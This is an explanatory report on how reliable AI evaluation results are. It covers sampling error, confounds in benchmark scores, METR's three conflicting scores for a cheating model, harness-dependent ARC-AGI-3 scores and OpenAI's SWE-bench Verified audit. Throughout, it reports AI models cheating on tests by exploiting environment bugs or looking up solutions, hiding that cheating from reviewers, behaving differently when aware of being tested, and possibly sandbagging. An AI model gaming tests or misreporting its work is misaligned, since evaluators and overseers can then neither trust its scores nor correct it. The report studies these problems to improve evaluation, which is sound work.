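# How reliable AI safety evaluation results are, and how their known weaknesses are reported

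## What makes an evaluation result unreliable

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system, made up of tasks, a set-up in which the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the attempts. Developers run evaluations to find out what a new model can do and whether it behaves safely. They publish many of the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release. Independent bodies and government institutes also test models, and whoever runs a test is called the evaluator. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Lawmakers now rely on benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, points to several articles of the European Union's AI Act in which benchmarks play a part.

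Evaluators often know that a result is unreliable before they publish it. The model may have cheated or recognised that it was being tested. The questions may have leaked into its training data, or the program that marks the answers may make mistakes. Evaluators then have to decide how to handle the result.

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result, and validity is how well a result measures what people take it to measure. If students have seen an exam in advance, they will do well each time they take it, so their marks are reliable but not a valid measure of what they know. The heading of this section uses "unreliable" in its everyday sense, which covers both problems.

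### From the tasks to the published number

Take an evaluator who wants to know how well a model writes software, sets it 100 programming tasks and counts 83 successes.

Evaluators can't observe programming skill directly, so they infer it from how a model performs on a set of tasks. If a model solves 83 of 100 tasks and all of them are short bug fixes, the score measures bug fixing, not software engineering in general. Some tasks may also be broken. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible for any model to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports in its essay *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known coding benchmark because of infrastructure problems. The model's training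 data may also have included the tasks or their answers, which evaluators call contamination.

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and limits. In Epoch AI's comparison, changing only the harness moved coding scores by up to 15 points. The company that hosts the model also affects scores. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and counted technical errors as failures. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, according to figures in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts had cut answers short or returned nothing.

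Results also depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, for instance by rewording instructions or allowing more reasoning. Too little effort understates what the model can do, while tuning on the tasks that produce the final score overstates it, because the evaluator has in effect fitted the instructions to the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest unseen for the reported score.

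An automated grader, often a language model, marks each attempt as a success or failure. For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of software tests, and badly written tests will reject correct programs or accept wrong ones. The Network advises evaluators to compare a language model's grades with human grades on a representative sample, and statisticians can correct a score once they know the grader's error rates.

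At the statistical step, the evaluator converts 100 marks into a percentage and should add a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that developers tend to bold the best score without testing whether its lead could be due to chance.

Finally, a result can become unreliable in how it is reported. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that a report include at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. Even when a report is careful, its caveats can be dropped when others repeat the result. Epoch AI varied the prompts and settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, but noted that with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. The Decoder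 reported the same range as an effect of configuration and left out that caveat.

### The sampling error of 83 in 100

Suppose that nothing went wrong before the statistical step. The 83 still carries random error, because another 100 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. The quantity of interest is the success rate over that whole population, and the standard error measures how far a score from n tasks typically lies from it:

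√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.83 × 0.17/100) ≈ 0.038

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 90%. The textbook formula is a little off for small samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that methods of its type usually produce error bars that are too short when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. A common alternative is the Wilson interval, which appears in *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

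(p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 83 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval is 74.5% to 89.1%, close to the 74% to 89% that ISED gives for the same case. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate.

If another model scores 87 on the same 100 tasks, that therefore doesn't show it is better. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval for the difference of about −6 to +14 points. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task instead, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the interval shrinks to about −3 to +11, which still includes zero.

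A second source of random error is that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. An evaluator can average out this error by running each task several times, but the error from the choice of tasks remains. In a worked example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller finds that repeated runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Whether the error from the choice of tasks matters depends on what the evaluator claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). The interval of 74% to 89% is for generalized accuracy, and an evaluator who makes claims only about the 100 tasks can justify a narrower one.

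Related questions also make a score more uncertain, because ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 points calculated by treating the questions as independent.

Safety tests are often small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items, and that some researchers use subsets of 40 or 50. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 42% to 58%. Following the Network's advice on elicitation also shrinks the final test. It leaves perhaps 25 tasks of a 100-task benchmark for the final score, and 21 successes in 25 give an interval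 of 65% to 94%.

Running more tasks reduces this kind of error. At a success rate of 83%, the interval narrows to between 80.5% and 85.2% with 1,000 tasks, and to between 82.3% and 83.7% with 10,000.

Adding more tasks does not remove a confound, which is something other than the property of interest that moves the score. If a model's true success rate is 80%, but 15% of the tasks were in its training data and it gets all of those right, its expected score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.83. If no task leaked, but the grader wrongly passes 15% of failed attempts, the expected score is also 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.83. An evaluator could not tell from the score alone which of these had happened, or whether the true success rate was 83%. With 100 tasks, the confidence interval around 83% includes the true 80%. With 10,000 it excludes it, so the larger test makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong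 answer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) contains the same warning for social scientists: random error lowers reliability, while systematic error threatens validity even in large samples.

Language models are especially prone to systematic error. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that the statistical theories behind human testing treat mistakes as random, but a model's performance can shift systematically with the wording or formatting of a question.

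### Which way each confound pushes

Whether a flaw makes a model look safer or less safe than it is depends on what the evaluator is scoring. A capability score counts what a model managed to do, while a safety score counts how often it behaved as it should, for example by refusing a dangerous request or withstanding an attack. Developers also use capability scores as evidence about safety. If a model fails at tasks that would help someone build a weapon, they may conclude that it is safe to release. A flaw that lowers this kind of capability score therefore makes the model look both less capable and safer.

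| Confound | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high: the model recalls answers | Too high: the model has learned the right response to those particular requests |
| Cheating | Too high, if nobody catches it | Too high, if the model satisfies the grader without behaving well |
| Evaluation awareness | Too low if the model holds back; otherwise unclear | Too high, if the model behaves better under test |
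| Weak elicitation | Too low | Too high: half-hearted attacks fail |
| Grader error | Either way | Either way |
| Harness differences | Either way | Either way |

The directions in the table are tendencies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. It is fairly clear how contamination affects results, but the size of the effect is hard to establish afterwards. ISED recommends keeping a large part of a test set unpublished so that evaluators can compare a model's performance on the public and private parts.

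Cheating is better documented. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built. The model may find the solution during the test, or it may satisfy the grader without doing the task. In CAISI's past test records, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on an internal cybersecurity benchmark, while the lower bounds on two public benchmarks were 0.3% or less. Inflation of almost five points is larger than the gap between the two models in the example above. Cheating also distorts rankings, because a model that does the task as intended loses ground to one that cheats, as CAISI notes in NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*.

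AISI has since found that every model it checked for cheating attempted it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating remains in those results. If an evaluator detects cheating and counts it as misconduct, it lowers the model's safety score.

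Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or behaves as if it recognises, that it is being tested. The Network treats it as a threat to validity but doesn't say whether it raises or lowers scores, and cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A model that behaves better when observed will score as safer than it is. In capability evaluations, the worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that developers can make a model sandbag, but how often models do so unprompted is a separate question, so the table entry is conditional.

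Beyer and colleagues describe an example of weak elicitation in safety testing. A mistake in handling blank spaces cut the success rate of a standard automated attack by 28%, and an evaluator who missed it would have thought the model more resistant than it was. They also found that the same attack on another model succeeded 77% of the time with the developer's recommended standing instructions and 47% without them. Graders can also make a model look safer by mistaking harmful answers for refusals, or more dangerous by mistaking harmless answers for harmful ones.

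A flawed evaluation result is still informative if the evaluator knows the direction of the error. The score is a lower bound on the model's capability if the only problem is weak elicitation, and an upper bound if the only problem is contamination. Usually, however, several confounds act together. If the test has leaked and the harness is poor, the score may be too high, too low or correct by accident.

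### Five things to do with a weak result

An evaluator who knows of such a flaw has five options.

1. Publish the result bare. Readers get "83%" and no warning.
2. Publish it with a caveat. The evaluator states the interval and describes the flaw, for example that some tasks may have leaked, and leaves readers to judge how much that matters. ISED recommends this, and so does the Network where a model has remarked that it is being tested.
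3. Attach a grade. The evaluator makes the judgement and expresses it on a fixed scale, such as high, medium or low confidence. Caveats and grades are both reliability labels, meaning marks or statements about how far to trust a result, but only grades allow a quick comparison across many results.
4. Repair the test and rerun it. The Network asks evaluators to record each problem and consider rerunning the affected part. Repairs take time, which is scarce before a release, and scores from the repaired test are no longer strictly comparable with older ones.
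5. Withhold the result. The evaluator decides that the number would mislead more than it would inform, much as many public services suppress figures that rest on too few cases.

ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions, attack methods and part of the test set, but still report the model's results. It sets no threshold for how weak an evaluation must be before its score should go unpublished. That leaves the decision to the evaluator, who is often also the developer. A developer can have reasons other than poor measurement for keeping a score private.

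## METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published three conflicting scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and stated that it trusted none of them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. OpenAI had given METR early access to Sol, then the company's newest model, and METR tested it on its usual set of software tasks. Sol cheated so often that the score depended on how METR counted the cheating. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) puts the model's "time horizon" at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the counting rule.

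### The 50% time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

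METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

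ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours, β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is one half.

The estimate is reliable only if there are enough tasks near the crossing point. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that five of the 228 tasks are that long. Scores of 71 or 270 hours are therefore extrapolations from shorter tasks.

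The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose at close to the assumed rate elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time. The human times are also uncertain. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, while the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. These errors matter for comparing models, but they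 are small compared with the gap between 11 and 270 hours.

### Three ways to count a cheated run

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers check the flagged runs. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It normally counts cheating runs as failures, but for Sol it also calculated scores with those runs dropped and with them counted as successes.

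An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten 4-hour tasks and solves eight without cheating. It then attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and passes the other four by cheating.

| Cheated runs | Invented model at 16 hours | Invented model's horizon | Sol's horizon | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9.5 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
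| Drop | 3 of 6 (50%) | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | 141 hours | over 270 hours | none given |

With only two points, the curve passes through both. Success of 80% at 4 hours gives log-odds of 1.39, and success of 30% at 16 hours gives −0.85. The log-odds fall by 2.23 over two doublings of task length, or 1.12 per doubling. They therefore reach zero, which is 50% success, 1.24 doublings beyond 4 hours, so the horizon is 4 × 2^1.24, or about 9.5 hours. If success at 16 hours is 70% instead, the log-odds fall by only 0.27 per doubling and reach zero after 5.14 doublings. The horizon is then about 141 hours, far beyond any task the model attempted.

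When the curve is flat, small errors in the success rate also change the horizon a lot. Raising the invented model's success rate at 16 hours from 70% to 75% would move its horizon from 141 hours to about 3,200, whereas lowering the rate from 30% to 25% would move it from 9.5 hours to 8.7. Sol's upper limit of 11,400 hours probably has a similar cause. Dropping the cheated runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

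The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. The Decoder gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours. That is above Sol's score under the standard rule but may be well below its scores under the other two. An earlier OpenAI model may have had a milder version of this problem. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed, though the article is marked as AI-generated and so is a weak source. By those figures, allowing cheating raised GPT-5.4's score by a factor of a little over two, compared with about 24 or more for Sol.

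Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Marking cheated runs as failures assumes it could not have solved those tasks honestly, and marking them as successes assumes it could. Dropping them assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as it did on similar ones where it didn't cheat.

All three scores also depend on reviewers catching the cheating, because a cheating run they miss counts as a success under every rule. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore not a secure lower bound. AISI found that asking models whether they cheated cannot replace review, because in its cybersecurity tests they did not consistently admit to cheating and often left it out of their written reasoning.

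### Cheating in other agent tests

METR's tasks are agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. These tools often make it possible to pass without doing the task. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, Hamin and Edelman found that models passed by looking up answers online in at least 0.3% of runs.

In a later paper, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), 78 of 506 attempts on Cybench passed with signs of cheating, or about 15%, compared with Hamin and Edelman's 0.3%. The researchers ran 22 models once each on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. The models passed 210 of the attempts, or 41.5%, but the rate fell to 26.1% without the passes that showed signs of cheating. The only model that never cheated solved none of the puzzles.

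Part of the difference comes from the set-up. Kouremetis and colleagues gave the models web search and, in this first round, didn't tell them not to look up solutions. They also counted searches that named the puzzle or its competition, even if the model found no answer. It is debatable whether looking up a solution is cheating when nobody has forbidden it, but a pass that may rest on a published solution is poor evidence of hacking skill either way.

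METR's three rules give different success rates when applied to the same data. Counting all 167 attempts with signs of cheating as failures gives 26.1%, and counting the passes among them as successes gives 41.5%. Dropping them leaves 132 successes in 339 attempts, or 38.9%. The rates differ by at most about 15 percentage points because a plain success rate involves no extrapolation to longer tasks.

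Kouremetis and colleagues also found evidence about the assumption behind METR's standard rule. When they repeated the runs with an instruction not to cheat, the rate of clean solutions rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 puzzles in the first runs, 8 of them cleanly. With the instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly, so counting its earlier cheated passes as failures had understated how many puzzles it could solve.

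If 36.0% is a fair estimate of what the models could do honestly, the raw score of 41.5% was closer to the truth than the corrected score of 26.1%. The evidence is limited because each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition. The researchers estimate that chance alone can move one model's total by about four puzzles, although Opus 4.8's gain of twelve is too large to be explained by chance.

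Another re-count, in *CTFusion* (2026), points the other way. An agent built on the older model GPT-4.1 solved 14.44% of the problems on a different hacking benchmark, and 9.44% when set up not to cheat. Much of its cheating seems to have been on problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Counting cheating as failure may therefore be roughly right for a weak model but much too harsh for a strong one. If so, the score of 11.3 hours understates Sol's ability. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rerun with stricter instructions might have given a more usable estimate.

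Evaluators still need to check for cheating even when they tell models not to cheat. Under a sterner warning that threatened automatic failure, the models tried to cheat in 8.5% of attempts, and eight of the 22 passed at least once by cheating. The language model that Kouremetis and colleagues used as a first reviewer also tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a keyword search and human review. Long tasks tend to produce long transcripts, so cheating may be hardest to catch on the tasks that most affect a time horizon.

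Hamin and Edelman encourage evaluators to use AI tools to search transcripts and to share their review methods with their results. The method matters even when the reported rate is low. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in a range of tasks, cautions that a low score shows only that an agent did not take those opportunities.

### What METR concluded about risk

METR rejected all three scores but still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI went further in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), placing Sol below even the lower threshold for self-improvement, High.

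METR based its judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Cheating may have inflated the benchmark scores too, but that would strengthen METR's case. If Sol cheats more than its rivals and still doesn't score far above them, it is unlikely to be far more capable. Weak elicitation would have the opposite effect, because the scores would then understate what Sol can do. The trend is weaker support, because it describes what to expect of an ordinary new model, and a test before release is supposed to catch a model that departs from it.

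METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and that OpenAI had itself noticed and reported incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to evade detection. A low rate of misbehaviour would then be hard to interpret, especially as METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment.

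METR says at the start of its report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR explains in a footnote that both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

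If readers trust METR's word, they can therefore take the published conclusions as its own. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence of what METR concluded, because a blocked conclusion may not be mentioned in the text at all.

METR disclosed such gaps in its later work at Anthropic. It examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could also redact non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

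### METR's later tests

Before Sol, in a February 2026 progress report, METR had already described its task suite as nearly saturated and called for longer tasks. METR's policy is to publish an estimate on its time-horizon tracking page once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. In August 2026, the latest entry in the page's update log was for Claude Mythos Preview in May, and there was no entry for Sol. Sol's absence fits the policy, though METR also skips some models for lack of capacity.

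On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence from new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than the old ones and sometimes more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

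Using longer tasks raises the level at which the measurement becomes unreliable, but evaluators still have to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheated. Open-ended tasks are also harder to score, because a program can't simply check the answer.

### How news reports carried the caveat

Journalists mostly reported METR's warning about Sol but omitted details. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* quoted METR's statement that none of the numbers was robust and gave the scores of 11.3 and 270 hours. It described the third score, 71 hours, as unusably uncertain but did not print the figure. The Decoder also reported the warning and the scores of 11.3 and 270 hours, and omitted the third.

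eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gave all three scores, with the interval for the lowest. The trade magazine R&D World gave all three as well, with the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. That interval does more than any of the scores to show how little METR could conclude once it had dropped the cheated runs.

Coverage of the smaller qualifications was less accurate. METR had compared Sol only with public models tested on the same harness. eWeek kept that condition, but Transformer wrote that Sol broke rules more than any model METR had tested to date. The business site Enterprise DNA wrongly attributed the score of 270 hours to counting some "undetected" cheating as success. METR had counted the cheating it detected, and it could not have re-scored runs that no one had flagged.

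### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Scores can conflict even when the measurement hasn't failed. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and endorsed both. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

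METR scored one set of runs in three ways, whereas ARC Prize ran the test under two conditions. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. It has promised to report both scores on its leaderboard and to label each condition clearly.

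The labels don't show that Astra's best Standard score came at the "max" reasoning effort setting and its best Provider Adapter score at "high", a lower setting. At "max", Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, respectively. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with effort set to "none".

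OpenAI announced in the opening of its launch post that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, but did not name the harness there. The post also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. ARC Prize obtained that figure with the Provider Adapter harness, and its own opening summary also leaves out the harness.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web acknowledged that its launch coverage had printed the mismatched scores without a caveat. The mismatch exaggerated Astra's lead, because OpenAI showed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing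 conversations also tripled Sol's score.

Other writers kept the label. Buntz (2026) put both conditions in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the software developer Willison gave both scores and their costs on his blog. METR's warning about Sol was probably repeated more often because the conflict between the scores was the news, whereas Astra's 99.9% made a headline by itself.

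## SWE-bench and the choice to label, repair or retire a flawed benchmark

Unlike METR's problem with Sol, which concerned one model, a flaw in a benchmark affects every model tested on it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench, and it became a standard coding benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was too flawed to measure the best models and stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Epoch AI still publishes scores on SWE-bench Verified, under the label "Flawed".

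### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real request to fix or improve software. Users post these requests, called "issues", on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer then proposes a change, called a pull request, to resolve the issue, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. SWE-bench uses issues and their fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix, called a patch.

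Software tests that the model can't see then grade the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Others pass both before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

The tests for the fix come from the same pull request as the human solution. A developer wrote them to check that solution, so they can reject a different one that works equally well. In one problem from the original SWE-bench, the issue reported that the software ignored one of its settings. The tests required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

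To remove flawed problems, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. Three developers looked at each problem and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the description was and how badly the tests screened out valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if even one developer gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major fault. That eliminated 68.3% of the problems and left about 540, from which OpenAI selected 500 for a new version of the benchmark. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark with its best harness, and it solved 33.2% of the new version. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from an easier mix of problems.

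The 500 problems cover a narrow part of software engineering. In a review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The developers who screened the problems thought an experienced engineer could fix about nine in ten within an hour. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and all are public. OpenAI warned at the release that training data taken from the internet probably included some of them.

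OpenAI used SWE-bench as evidence in its Preparedness Framework, which counted software engineering skill towards a model's risk from acting autonomously. In 2024, OpenAI was concerned that faulty tests understated that skill.

### How the harness changes a coding score

Changing the harness can move a coding score by much more than the 15 points in Epoch AI's comparison. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, with an early harness and 28.3% with the best one. Brand and Denain give later examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, while Epoch AI's harness produced 33%. Brand and Denain also found that some models often failed to operate the tools in Epoch AI's harness, so those runs failed regardless of whether the model could fix the bug.

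Epoch AI rebuilt its set-up for the benchmark in February 2026, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, changing the harness, the computing environments and the limit on how much text a model could process. Scores rose significantly, although the problems stayed the same. Epoch AI re-ran key models and left the older results out of its default graph. It also excludes 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, but this makes little difference to scores. The same exclusion would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

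The larger of these effects exceed the progress developers were reporting. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

That slow progress prompted the audit, because OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

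They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't specify. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how tests can be too narrow. The human fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before the tests can check its solution. In a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests are too wide. The original pull request resolved three issues, but the problem description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

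The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems. OpenAI chose them because o3 struggled with them, so they were more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gave the figure as a share of the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 flawed problems instead of 82. If those 297 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 41%, roughly half what the best models had already achieved.

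OpenAI's choice of problems also limited which faults it could find. Even strong models tend to fail tests that wrongly reject good patches, which puts those problems among the 138 it audited, while problems whose tests wrongly accept bad patches tend to be passed and so are likely to be among the 362 it left out. The audit therefore revealed little about how often the benchmark accepts bad patches.

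OpenAI's evidence of contamination began with its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that parameter and the approximate version of Django that introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every problem in the benchmark. Each could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the description word for word for at least some problems. GPT-5 had seen the answers and might have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

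This is good evidence that contamination affected models from all three developers, but OpenAI published only examples, so readers can't tell how many of the 500 problems the models remembered or how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI also wrote that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gave no figures.

### Scores above the implied ceiling

The audit implies a ceiling. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be:

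(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%

When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, so the ceiling looked plausible. Developers have since reported higher scores. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. According to the blog, the evaluator vals.ai also measured 95.0% for Fable 5.

A score of 95.0% means 475 passes and 25 failures. Even if all 25 failures were on flawed problems, Fable 5 must have passed the other 57 flawed problems. At most 33 of those had overly wide tests or miscellaneous faults, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 24 of the 49 problems whose tests require unstated details.

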